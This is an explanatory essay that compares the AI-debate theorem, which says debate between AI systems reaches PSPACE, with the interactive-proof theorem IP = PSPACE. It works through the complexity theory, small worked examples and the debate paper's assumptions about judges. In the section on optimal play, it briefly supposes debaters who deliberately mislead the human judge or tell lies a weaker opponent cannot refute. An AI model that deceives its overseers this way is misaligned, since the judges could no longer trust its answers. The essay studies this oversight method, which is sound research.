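# Alternation and interaction in the claim that AI debate reaches PSPACE

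## Two theorems about the same class of problems

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, each trying to win, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. In the theorem, a fast but limited computer program replaces the human judge. If both debaters play optimally, a debate can then settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems.

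Complexity theory has an older and more famous theorem about PSPACE, called IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for "interactive proofs". It shows that a limited program can also get trustworthy answers to every PSPACE question from a single powerful machine that may be lying, as long as the program can toss coins and base its questions on the results. This theorem can't simply be cited in support of debate, because the conditions differ. The debate theorem needs two opponents who both play optimally, while IP = PSPACE needs randomness and a good deal of algebra. Anyone who wants to apply a PSPACE claim to real AI systems and real judges has to know which set of conditions to check.

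### P, NP and PSPACE

Both theorems concern yes/no questions about an input of length n, such as a map, a list of cities or a position in a board game. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as a rough definition of "feasible". When n = 100, n³ is one million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

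P is the class of yes/no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. One example is whether a chain of friends links two given people on Facebook. A program can start from one of them, mark that person's friends, then the friends of those friends, and continue until it reaches the other person or runs out of new people. It looks at each friendship at most a couple of times, so it finishes in polynomial time.

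NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives another Facebook example, asking whether there are 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a list of 300 such users would be a certificate, because a program could check it by looking up only 44,850 pairs. (Strictly, the size of the group has to be part of the input, since trying all groups of any fixed size takes polynomial time, though with a huge exponent.) There is no obvious short certificate for a "no" answer, which would have to show that no such group exists.

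PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can decide with an amount of memory polynomial in n and no limit on time. Irving and colleagues give the example of whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go with a limited number of turns. A program can answer by playing out every possible game, one after another. It stores only the current game and which branches it has already tried, then reuses the same memory for the next game, so it needs little memory even though it would take far too long to be practical. A program can likewise count the primes below 2ⁿ by testing the numbers one at a time and keeping a running total.

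As far as anyone knows, Go lacks a certificate. A strong first move cannot serve as one, because checking it requires an answer to every reply, then to every reply to that answer, and so on. Irving and colleagues point out that we cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, unless we are about as strong as AlphaZero.

Each of the three classes contains the one before it. A question in P needs no certificate, so it is also in NP. A program with polynomial memory can answer any question in NP by trying every possible certificate, reusing the same memory each time. Whether the classes are different is a harder question, discussed below.

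### Judges, debaters, verifiers and provers

In the debate theorem, the *judge* is a polynomial-time algorithm that reads a finished debate and names the winner. It replaces the human judge of the original proposal. The two *debaters* have unlimited computing power. Both see the question and state their answers, then take turns making statements until they reach a limit. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each values the truth only as a means of winning. *Optimal play* means that each debater uses a winning strategy whenever it has one.

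In the theorem about interactive proofs, the limited party is the *verifier*. It too runs in polynomial time, but it takes part in the conversation. It tosses coins, asks questions that depend on the results, and accepts or rejects at the end. It talks to a single *prover*, with no opponent there to contradict what the prover says. The prover also has unlimited computing power, and it tries to make the verifier accept, lying if that helps.

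NP is the case with the least interaction. The prover sends one message, the certificate, and the verifier checks it without sending anything back.

### The formulas T and F

A quantified Boolean formula is a statement about variables that can each be true or false (1 or 0), in which every variable comes with either "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃). Two very small ones are enough to show what matters about them:

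T: ∀y ∃z (y ≠ z), "for all y there exists z with y different from z"

F: ∃z ∀y (y ≠ z), "there exists z such that for all y, y differs from z"

T is true because z can be 1 when y is 0, and 0 when y is 1. F is false because z = 0 fails when y is 0, and z = 1 fails when y is 1. The two formulas differ only in the order of their quantifiers, just as "every lock has a key" differs from "one key opens every lock".

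One can also read each formula as a game. One player picks the "there exists" variable and wants the condition to hold, while the other picks the "for all" variable and wants it to fail. They move in the order the variables appear. In T, the player who picks z moves last and wins by choosing the opposite of y. In F, that player moves first and loses because the opponent copies the choice. A formula is true exactly when the "there exists" player can force a win. Complexity theorists call the switching between the two quantifiers *alternation*.

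If every quantifier is "there exists", the question is in NP, since a list of values that makes the condition true is a short certificate. When the quantifiers alternate, a list of values is not enough. Certifying T requires a small table that gives 1 for y = 0 and 0 for y = 1. Real instances have many more variables. In a formula with fifty "for all" variables, the last "there exists" choice may depend on all fifty, and its table can then have 2⁵⁰ rows, about a million billion.

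A program can still decide such a formula using little memory, by trying the values one combination at a time, so the problem is in PSPACE. It is also *PSPACE-complete*, because an algorithm can translate any PSPACE question, including the Go question, in polynomial time into a quantified Boolean formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes. A protocol that settles every quantified Boolean formula therefore gives a protocol for all of PSPACE.

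### The theorems side by side

In their debate theorem, Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

IP = PSPACE means that every problem in PSPACE has a randomized polynomial-time verifier that a prover can convince of a true claim but will almost certainly fail to convince of a false one, whatever the prover does.

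| | Debate theorem | IP = PSPACE |
|---|---|---|
| Who addresses the checker | Two opponents in a zero-sum game | One untrusted prover |
| The checker | Polynomial-time judge | Polynomial-time verifier |
| Does the checker need coins? | No | Yes |
| Assumption about the powerful parties | Both play optimally | None, if the claim is false |
| Chance of a wrong answer | None, under optimal play | Small, and the verifier can make it smaller |

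Neither arrangement can solve problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can, given enough time, work through all the possible conversations and calculate the outcome of the best play.

The two theorems are easy to confuse because they concern the same class of problems, and in both, a weak checker gets correct answers from far stronger parties over many rounds of exchange.

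The formula F illustrates the difference. Suppose a debater argues that F is true and proposes z = 0. The opponent answers y = 0, the judge sees that the values are equal, and the debater loses. If a single prover chose both values instead, it could offer z = 0 and y = 1, and a verifier who checked only that they differ would accept a false claim. With no opponent to choose a y that exposes the lie, the verifier has to catch it by asking random questions, and the proof of IP = PSPACE first turns the formula into algebra so that those questions work. The debate theorem needs neither random questions nor algebra, because the opponent exposes the false claim.

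The term "interactive proof" adds to the confusion because it is used in two senses. Complexity theorists mostly use it for proofs with one prover. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, uses IP for these and MIP for the kind with several provers. Some writers on AI safety use the term for a verifier with any number of provers, which makes debate an interactive proof with two competing provers. "Interactive proofs reach PSPACE" is true in both senses but for different reasons, so a reader who sees it in an article on debate may well think of the wrong proof. From here on, "interactive proof" means one with exactly one prover, which excludes debate.

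### Does debate go beyond NP?

Irving and colleagues contrast debate with direct judging, where a single AI system presents an answer and the judge checks it. They note that direct judging covers only NP, which suggests that adding a second debater lets the judge decide more problems. It does if PSPACE is larger than NP. If the two classes were equal, every winning Go position would have a short certificate, and one AI system could prove the win with one message. If even P and PSPACE were equal, the judge could work out the answer alone. The debate theorem would remain true in either case, but it would no longer be much of an argument for holding debates.

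Nobody has proved that the classes differ, though Irving and colleagues state in one place that #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions, is strictly smaller than PSPACE. A proof of that would also prove P ≠ PSPACE. Their theorem does not depend on this mistake.

Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, writes that P ≠ PSPACE is widely believed but that little progress has been made towards proving it. A proof requires a problem that a computer can solve with memory proportional to n but that no algorithm can solve in time nᵏ, for any k. For general models of computation, earlier researchers had shown only that some problems solvable in linear memory need about n log n steps. Williams raised this to nearly n² for the multitape Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, by showing that a computation of t steps on such a machine needs at most about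 √(t log t) memory. The result surprised him because many researchers had assumed for decades that no saving of that order was possible. P ≠ PSPACE would follow if someone could reduce the memory to t^ε for every ε above zero, which is a much stronger bound than a square root.

The separation that matters for debate, NP ≠ PSPACE, is at least as hard to prove as P ≠ PSPACE. Since P lies inside NP, a proof that NP ≠ PSPACE would also prove P ≠ PSPACE. A proof that P ≠ NP would do the same, but it would leave open whether NP and PSPACE differ.

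A statement from early 2025 needs checking, because AI systems have since settled a number of old questions in complexity theory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolve 372 open problems, and Fortnow remarked the next day that none of them makes progress on P versus NP. Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which conjectured that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about formulas with only "there exists" in front, needs time 2 to the power cn for some fixed c above zero. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives a new running time whose exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n). This is slower than n, but polynomial time would need an exponent of the order of log n.

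The closest result came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that can only add and multiply. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers, and the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential-time result, and he raised it to 96% after the new proof. He would not guess whether a proof of P ≠ NP might take a week or more than a year. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity on 3 December that he does not expect to see one in his lifetime, from humans or machines.

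All of this concerns P and NP, and in principle somebody could separate NP from PSPACE without resolving P versus NP. It is very unlikely that anyone had done so by early December 2026. In his November post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow ranked VP ≠ VNP as the field's most important result of the year, and a proof of NP ≠ PSPACE would surely have outranked it. It is therefore still a conjecture that debate goes beyond NP, though most complexity theorists would be astonished if it were false.

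## The 2018 debate theorem: two opponents and a quantified formula

Irving and colleagues build up to their theorem by starting with a judge who hears no debate and then adding one statement at a time. One debater, Alice, argues that the answer to a question q is yes, and the other, Bob, argues that it is no. The judge is a polynomial-time program H that reads q and all the debaters' statements, then outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins.

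### From no statements to polynomially many

Without any statements, H has to answer the question alone, so it can only decide problems in P. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, where people train a system on answers they can produce themselves. If Alice may make a single statement x, that statement can be a certificate, which lets H decide problems in NP. They compare this to reinforcement learning, where people only need to be able to score the system's answers.

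A second statement lets Bob reply. The answer is now yes if Alice has a statement x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob gives, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Suppose the question is whether a long true/false formula has an equivalent of half its length. Alice writes a shorter formula, and Bob tries to name values of the variables for which the two formulas differ. H only has to evaluate both formulas for those values. Without Bob, H would have to compare them for every combination of values, or use a shortcut that nobody knows of.

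Problems of this two-statement form make up the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, which Larry Stockmeyer and his adviser Albert Meyer introduced in 1972. Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, recounts how the hierarchy grew out of their work on one such problem, whether a formula has a shorter equivalent. Each further statement adds a quantifier and moves the debate up one level.

| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class |
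|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Second level of the hierarchy |
| n, the same for every question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | n-th level of the hierarchy |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

The formulas in the last two rows look the same, but for PSPACE the number of statements has to grow with the length of the question. If every debate has ten statements, debate reaches the tenth level of the hierarchy, however long the question is, whereas a rule such as "n² statements for a question of length n" sets no fixed limit. If some fixed number were enough for all of PSPACE, the hierarchy would stop growing at that level. Fortnow reports that many complexity theorists conjecture that it never stops, but proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP.

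### Playing T and F

The formulas T and F make very short debates, in which the judge outputs 1 if y and z differ. In T, ∀y ∃z (y ≠ z), Bob picks y and Alice wins by answering with the opposite value. In F, ∃z ∀y (y ≠ z), Alice has to pick z first, and Bob wins by copying her. Alice speaks first in the theorem, so in T she opens with a statement the judge ignores. This corresponds to adding a dummy variable, the usual remedy, which Minea (2019) mentions in *PSPACE-Completeness. Games*.

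H is the same program in both debates. It only compares two values and never works out whether the formula is true. The debate gives the right answer because of the order in which the debaters speak and because each makes the best move available. If Bob blundered in F by answering z = 0 with y = 1, Alice would win, and H would receive the same pair of values as in a debate on T that she deserved to win.

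### The proof in the paper

The proof that Irving and colleagues give is two sentences long. For a problem in PSPACE, they choose a judge H and a polynomial number of statements n such that the answer to q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

is true. A debate with H as the judge then gives the answer, because Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true.

The only difficult step is showing that a suitable H and n exist. For this the paper cites Theorem 8.9 of a standard textbook, *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*, which states that deciding quantified Boolean formulas is PSPACE-complete. The paper cites no work on interactive proofs, and its argument does not use IP = PSPACE. Fortnow points out that Adi Shamir's proof of IP = PSPACE itself uses the same theorem about quantified formulas.

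### Debate reaches PSPACE

Michael Sipser, the textbook's author, goes through the proof in detail in *PSPACE-Completeness*, a lecture recorded at MIT. The proof begins with a program that solves some PSPACE problem. The program's *configuration* at any moment is everything that determines what it does next, including the contents of its memory and its place in the instructions. If 100 bits are enough to describe a configuration, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ configurations. A program that returned to an earlier configuration would loop forever, so a program that always halts must finish within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If it also clears its memory before answering yes, there is a single "yes" configuration, and the question becomes whether the starting configuration leads to that one within 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

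Alice could prove this by writing out the whole run, but the run may be far too long. The way round this is to cut it in half repeatedly. Let Rₖ(a, b) mean that configuration a leads to configuration b in at most 2ᵏ steps. This is true exactly when there is a midpoint m such that a leads to m, and m leads to b, in at most half as many steps each:

Rₖ(a, b) = ∃m [Rₖ₋₁(a, m) and Rₖ₋₁(m, b)]

But Rₖ₋₁ appears twice, so the formula doubles in length at every level. After 100 levels it contains 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the condition for a single step. It is then no shorter than Alice's written-out run, which it only restates in another notation. Sipser tells his students that they should have been suspicious, because the formula contains only "there exists".

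The cure is to replace "and" with "for all":

Rₖ(a, b) = ∃m ∀(c, d) ∈ {(a, m), (m, b)} Rₖ₋₁(c, d)

In words, there is a midpoint m such that, for each half, the start leads to the end. Rₖ₋₁ now appears only once. Each level adds only enough symbols to describe a few configurations, and the finished formula's length is roughly the square of a configuration's length. According to Sipser, the people at MIT who worked on this proof in the 1970s called this technique the abbreviation trick.

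Bun (2023), in *PSPACE-Completeness of TQBF, Logspace Computation*, presents the same argument as a game before writing any formula, and that game is already a debate. Alice names a midpoint, Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice then names the midpoint of that half. After 100 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks whether the program goes from c to d in that step. Alice has written 100 configurations of 100 bits each and Bob has made 100 one-bit choices, so the transcript has about 10,100 bits, although the run may have 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

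If Alice's original claim is true, she can name the real midpoint in every round. Both halves are then true, so she has a true claim to defend whichever one Bob picks. If her original claim is false, no midpoint makes both halves true. Bob can then pick a false half in every round, so Alice is still defending a false claim when the judge checks the last step.

Bob can point to the false half whenever Alice lies. If the judge instead chose a half by tossing a coin, a lying Alice would arrange for only one half to be false. The judge would then have to land on the false half 100 times in a row to catch her, which has a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A verifier with no opponent to help therefore needs much better questions, and the proof of IP = PSPACE uses algebra to create them, in a step called arithmetization.

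### Debate stays inside PSPACE

To show that debate can settle only problems in PSPACE, we need a program that uses little memory to work out who wins under optimal play. It can go through all possible debates by backtracking. For T, it tries y = 0 and looks for a reply that helps Alice. It finds that z = 0 fails but z = 1 works, so y = 0 doesn't help Bob. It then erases this work, tries y = 1, and finds that z = 0 works. Alice wins in both cases, so T is true. The program checks three complete debates but stores only one at a time, along with a record of its place in the search.

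The same procedure works for longer debates. On Alice's turns, the program checks whether at least one statement leads to a win for her, and on Bob's turns, it checks whether every statement does. It only needs enough memory to hold the current debate and let H judge it.

Theorem 1 of Irving and colleagues covers only the other direction, that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. The section heading gives the full equation, DEBATE = PSPACE, and the text just before the theorem says that a polynomial number of rounds gives PSPACE, but the paper does not prove that debate goes no further. The standard backtracking argument proves this. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2018 paper for the result that debates of polynomial length with polynomial-time judges are equal in power to PSPACE.

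The limit on the number of turns matters, however. Turn-limited Go is in PSPACE because a whole game fits into the program's memory. Checkers has no polynomial limit on the number of turns, and Fortnow notes that checkers on a board of arbitrary size is complete for exponential time, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

Backtracking is an example of polynomial-depth recursion, which Irving and colleagues use to relate debate to *amplification*. In amplification, an earlier proposal by Christiano and others, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions for an AI system. PSPACE can be defined by polynomial-length games or by polynomial-depth recursion. Irving and colleagues match debate to the first definition and amplification to the second, so they expect the two methods to have similar capabilities in theory.

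### Where the theorem comes from

None of this complexity theory was new in 2018. In 1973, Stockmeyer and Meyer published the result that deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is PSPACE-complete. According to Fortnow, they had found a new way to look at memory without realising it, and Stockmeyer and others didn't work out the general idea until 1976, in two conference papers.

The journal version, *Alternation* (1981), defines a machine that can have several possible next steps. In some configurations it accepts if at least one of those steps leads to acceptance, and in others only if all of them do. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer prove that the problems such a machine can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. Their proof has the same two halves as the one above. To show that the machine can solve every problem in PSPACE, they have it guess a midpoint of the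 run and require both parts to check out, and to show that it can solve no others in polynomial time, they use an ordinary program that searches the tree of possibilities while reusing memory. They also show that limiting the number of switches between "at least one" and "all" gives the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, so *Alternation* already contains most of the debate paper's ladder of complexity classes, without the comparisons to machine learning.

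The judge, too, has a precedent in Fortnow's 2005 survey. To explain alternation, Fortnow imagines two players who take turns writing down bits, and a fixed polynomial-time judge who looks at the bits and names the winner. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete. He discusses interactive proofs in a separate part of the survey. Irving and colleagues added the idea of training AI systems to play this game and using a person as the judge.

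### Counting the primes below 16

The paper's most concrete protocol counts the primes below 2ⁿ. Suppose n = 4 and Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her claim about the upper half. Bob then picks a half in which her count is wrong, and they repeat the procedure there.

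| Range in dispute | Actual primes | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 2 in 8 to 11, 1 in 12 to 15 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 to 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 8 to 9, 1 in 10 to 11 | 8 to 9 |
| 8 to 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 for 8, 1 for 9 | 9 |

After four halvings, Alice is left with the claim that 9 is prime. The judge tests 9, finds that it is 3 × 3, and names Bob the winner. Apart from this one test, the judge only checks that Alice's numbers add up.

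Hiding the extra prime somewhere else would not have helped Alice. Her two counts must add up to a total that is too high, so at least one of them is always wrong. If she had claimed six, she could have given the correct count every time, and any number Bob ended up with would have proved her right.

For 100-bit numbers, the debate needs 100 halvings. The fastest exact prime-counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues could cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about a million billion steps when n = 100.

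Here too, random choices would work poorly in place of Bob's. In the debate above, each split has exactly one wrong half, so a judge who chose halves at random would catch Alice in only one debate out of 16. The protocol also uses no algebra beyond adding ordinary counts.

### What optimal play assumes

If Bob mistakenly disputes the range from 0 to 7 in the first round, Alice can win the debate with her false claim of seven primes. Her count of four is correct for that range, so she can give correct counts from then on. The judge then tests a number and finds that she is right about it, and nothing in the transcript looks wrong. Alice can also lose by mistake. If she correctly claims six primes but puts three of them below 8, both of her counts are wrong and Bob can win by disputing either.

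So optimal play takes much more than wanting to win. To dispute the correct half, Bob has to know how many primes it contains, and with 100-bit numbers the first half alone has 2⁹⁹ numbers. The theorem gives him unlimited computing power, so he can count them. Only the debater defending the right answer needs to play optimally, because a winning strategy beats every opponent. But if the judge knew in advance which debater that was, there would be no need for a debate, so we have to assume optimal play on both sides.

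The assumption also explains a rule that would seem unfair in a debate between people, who are supposed to learn from each other. In an example about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob replies with Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, Irving and colleagues say that Bob should win, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska. An optimal Alice has nothing to learn from Bob, so she would have opened with Hawaii if it were the best answer.

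Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system can play optimally, so approximately optimal play is what matters. They hope that debaters who play nearly optimally will sometimes miss an argument but will not deliberately mislead the judge, though they admit that this hope is "far from a solid argument". They think the theory could probably be adapted by using randomness to define approximately optimal play. This randomness would serve a different purpose from the verifier's coin flips in an interactive proof.

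"AI safety via debate" also calls for debaters of about equal strength, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using the same trained network for both sides largely equalizes their strength, but speaking first could still be an advantage or a disadvantage.

### The judge and the limits of the analogy

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments only as analogies and do not expect any practical learning algorithm to solve all of PSPACE. They think the theorem gives reason to hope that debate will be limited by the AI systems and their training rather than by the judge's limits. In the conclusion, they say their model is too simple in two ways. Its debaters have unlimited computing power, an assumption that later work on debate relaxes, and its judge is limited but never makes a mistake.

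The second of these is a strong assumption about a human judge. Someone who thinks that 9 is prime would declare Alice the winner of the debate in the table, however well Bob had played. People's mistakes are also often systematic. They tend to accept an argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion, so if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues take the PSPACE argument to mean that debate works above some level of judging ability, and they leave the question of whether people reach that level to experiments.

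The length of the debates is less of a worry, at least in theory. Irving and colleagues note that debate still reaches PSPACE if the judge can look at only a few neighbouring statements at a time, which helps because a person may be unable to keep a hundred statements in mind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since shown that the judge has to read very little of the transcript. Suppose the judge's program is a circuit with a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20-bit number of that gate and one bit each for its output and two inputs, which makes 23 bits in total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also found that letting the judge toss coins brings no improvement for PSPACE.

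Randomness causes more trouble when the question is about a random process. With the halving argument, the judge can check a simulation of a physical system over an exponential number of steps, as long as each state determines the next. If every step includes random noise, Alice can choose noise that favors her answer. Each step will look plausible to the judge, but the overall outcome may be extremely unlikely. The theorem holds again if the question specifies the random numbers, because the simulation is then deterministic. Irving and colleagues doubt that real AI systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially when the simulated system is chaotic, and they left finding a more natural protocol as an open problem.

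## One prover and a verifier with coins: how IP = PSPACE is proved

In a debate on F, Bob defeats Alice's lie by choosing y. An interactive proof has no opposing debater, so the verifier has to catch false claims with its own questions. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proved that the verifier can do this for every problem in PSPACE if it can toss coins.

The definition requires that if the claim is true, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3, and if the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3. Complexity theorists call the second requirement *soundness*. The two fractions are a convention, since the verifier can repeat the protocol and take the majority result, which makes errors exponentially rarer.

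The easy half of IP = PSPACE is showing that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, does this by adapting the kind of backtracking program that works for debates. The program takes the highest chance of acceptance wherever the prover speaks and the average over the coin tosses wherever the verifier speaks, which gives the best chance any prover has of making the verifier accept. The hard half is finding a protocol that works for every problem in PSPACE.

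### Why the verifier needs coins

If the verifier tosses no coins, each of its questions follows from the input and the answers so far, so a prover that knows the verifier's program can work out the whole conversation in advance. The prover could just as well send the verifier a transcript of both sides.

*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) uses this idea to prove that interactive proofs without coins reach only NP, so multiple rounds add nothing to a single message. The script serves as a certificate. A program checks that every question in it is the one the verifier would have asked at that point, and that the verifier accepts at the end. If the claim is true, an honest prover can produce an accepting script. If the claim is false, no accepting script exists, because if one existed, a dishonest prover could fool the verifier by reading its answers from it.

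The argument does not apply to debate, even though the judge there tosses no coins either. Bob's lines do not come from a known polynomial-time program, so nobody can check from the script whether he played well.

A verifier who tosses coins can test a single prover with questions the prover cannot predict. In Arora and Barak's example, Marla tells Arthur that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Arthur pours a cup of each behind her back, tossing a coin to decide which goes on the left, and Marla tells him which is which. If she is only guessing, her chance of being right 50 times in a row is 1 in 2⁵⁰. If Arthur always put the Coke on the left, she could pass without being able to taste the difference.

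The verifier also has to tolerate some risk of accepting a false claim. Arora and Barak point out that if no coin tosses can lead it to accept one, the class falls back to NP, because a single accepting conversation, together with its coin tosses, is then a certificate.

Coins alone are not enough, though. In the midpoint game, a verifier who chooses between the two halves at random hardly ever catches a liar who keeps each lie in one half. The verifier needs questions for which a lie in one place produces wrong answers almost everywhere, and polynomials provide them.

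### Arithmetization

Arithmetization replaces a true/false formula with a polynomial that has the same value whenever every variable is 0 or 1. It uses these rules:

| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a |
| a and b | ab |
| a or b | a + b − ab |
| for all y, P(y) | P(0) × P(1) |
| there exists y with P(y) | P(0) + P(1) − P(0)P(1) |

The last two rows are "and" and "or" again, applied to the cases y = 0 and y = 1.

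The condition in T and F is that y differs from z. Another way to put it is "y or z, and not both", which becomes

f(y, z) = (y + z − yz)(1 − yz).

If y and z are equal, one of the two factors is 0. If they differ, both factors are 1. So f agrees with the original condition on all four combinations of truth values.

But f also has values at other numbers. For example, f(5, 3) = (5 + 3 − 15)(1 − 15) = 98, which has no meaning in terms of true and false. The protocol depends on these extra values.

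To keep the numbers small, the prover and the verifier calculate modulo a prime, here 101. They replace each result with its remainder after division by 101, so 102 becomes 1 and −4 becomes 97. Because 101 is prime, they can also divide by any number except 0, so the numbers from 0 to 100 form a *finite field*.

In T, ∀y ∃z (y ≠ z), the inner quantifier combines f(y, 0) = y with f(y, 1) = 1 − y. The rule for "there exists" gives y + (1 − y) − y(1 − y), which simplifies to 1 − y + y². This polynomial is 1 at both y = 0 and y = 1, so "for all" gives 1 × 1 = 1, and T is true. In F, ∃z ∀y (y ≠ z), the inner quantifier multiplies f(0, z) = z by f(1, z) = 1 − z, which gives z − z². This is 0 at both z = 0 and z = 1, so "there exists" gives 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, and F is false.

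The verifier could do this calculation alone with two variables, but with fifty it would have to combine 2⁵⁰ values of the polynomial. It therefore leaves that work to the prover and checks the answers.

### An honest run on T

The prover claims that T has the value 1. It removes the outer quantifier and sends the polynomial that remains, 1 − y + y², as a list of three coefficients. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at 0 and 1 and confirms that the two values multiply to 1.

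If this is the right polynomial, T is true. To check this, the verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100 and substitutes it for y. If it draws 5, the prover's polynomial has the value 1 − 5 + 25 = 21, so the prover must now defend a new claim, that "there exists z" applied to f(5, z) gives 21.

In the second round, the prover sends 5 − 29z + 20z², which it says is f(5, z). Its value is 5 at z = 0 and −4 at z = 1, and the rule for "there exists" combines these into 5 − 4 + 20 = 21, as claimed. The verifier then draws z = 3, where the polynomial gives 5 − 87 + 180 = 98.

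No quantifiers are left, so the verifier computes f(5, 3) from the formula itself. It gets 98 as well and accepts.

An honest prover passes this test whatever numbers the verifier draws. The verifier has read two short polynomials and evaluated f only once. With fifty variables, it would still evaluate the formula's polynomial only once, even though the claim depends on its values at 2⁵⁰ combinations of 0 and 1.

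### A cheating run on F

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that F is true and so has value 1. The correct first-round polynomial is z − z². If the prover sends it, the verifier computes a + b − ab from its values a at z = 0 and b at z = 1, gets 0 instead of 1, and rejects immediately. The prover must instead send a polynomial that equals 1 at z = 0 or z = 1, since a + b − ab equals 1 only when a or b is 1.

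A clever choice is 1 + 17z + 16z². Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 34, and 1 + 34 − 34 = 1, so it passes the check. It also agrees with z − z² at z = 2 and z = 3. If the verifier draws either of these numbers, the prover's next claim is true, and the prover can be honest from then on.

A false polynomial from the prover can agree with the true one at no more than two points. Both have degree at most 2, so their difference does too, and a nonzero polynomial of that degree has at most two roots. The false polynomial is therefore wrong for at least 99 of the 101 numbers the verifier might draw.

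Suppose the verifier draws z = 4. The false polynomial gives 22, but the correct value is 4 − 16 = −12, which is 89 modulo 101. The prover must now defend the false claim that f(0, 4) × f(1, 4) is 22, so it has to lie again. The true polynomial for this round is 4 − 19y + 12y², but the prover sends 4 − 2y + 54y². Its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 56, and their product is 224, which is 22 modulo 101. This time the false and true polynomials agree at y = 0 and y = 2.

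The verifier draws y = 10, where the prover's polynomial gives 31. It computes f(10, 4) from the formula, gets 4, and rejects.

The prover had at most a 2 in 101 chance of escaping in each round, so its chance of getting a false claim accepted was at most 4/101, or about 4%. (The best possible cheat succeeds for 400 of the 10,201 possible pairs of draws.) A larger prime can make this chance as small as one likes. With a 100-bit prime, it is below 1 in 10²⁹.

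These odds hold only if the verifier rejects any polynomial of higher degree than the formula allows, which is 2 in both of these rounds. Without this limit, the prover could open with 1 + z − z² − z¹⁰⁰. Modulo 101, z¹⁰⁰ equals 1 for every z except 0, so this polynomial agrees with the right one at all 100 nonzero numbers. At z = 0 its value is 1, as the lie requires. The verifier would then miss the lie 100 times out of 101.

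The modulus has to be prime for a similar reason. Modulo 100, the polynomial z² − z has degree 2 but is zero at 0, 1, 25 and 76, so a cheating prover's polynomial could agree with the correct one at more points than their degree.

### From counting to quantifiers

This way of catching a liar predates Shamir's theorem by only two weeks. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and, independently, László Babai introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s, and most theorists thought they could do little more than NP. In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Babai recounts how that changed within a month. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends that several provers who cannot communicate with each other can prove the value of a *permanent*. The permanent of a matrix is defined like its determinant but without the minus signs, and is much harder to compute. On 13 December, Carsten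 Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan announced that one prover is enough, which extended interactive proofs from roughly NP to the whole polynomial hierarchy. Babai thinks that more than a dozen people then raced to reach PSPACE, knowing that the first e-mail would end the competition. Shamir sent that e-mail on 26 December.

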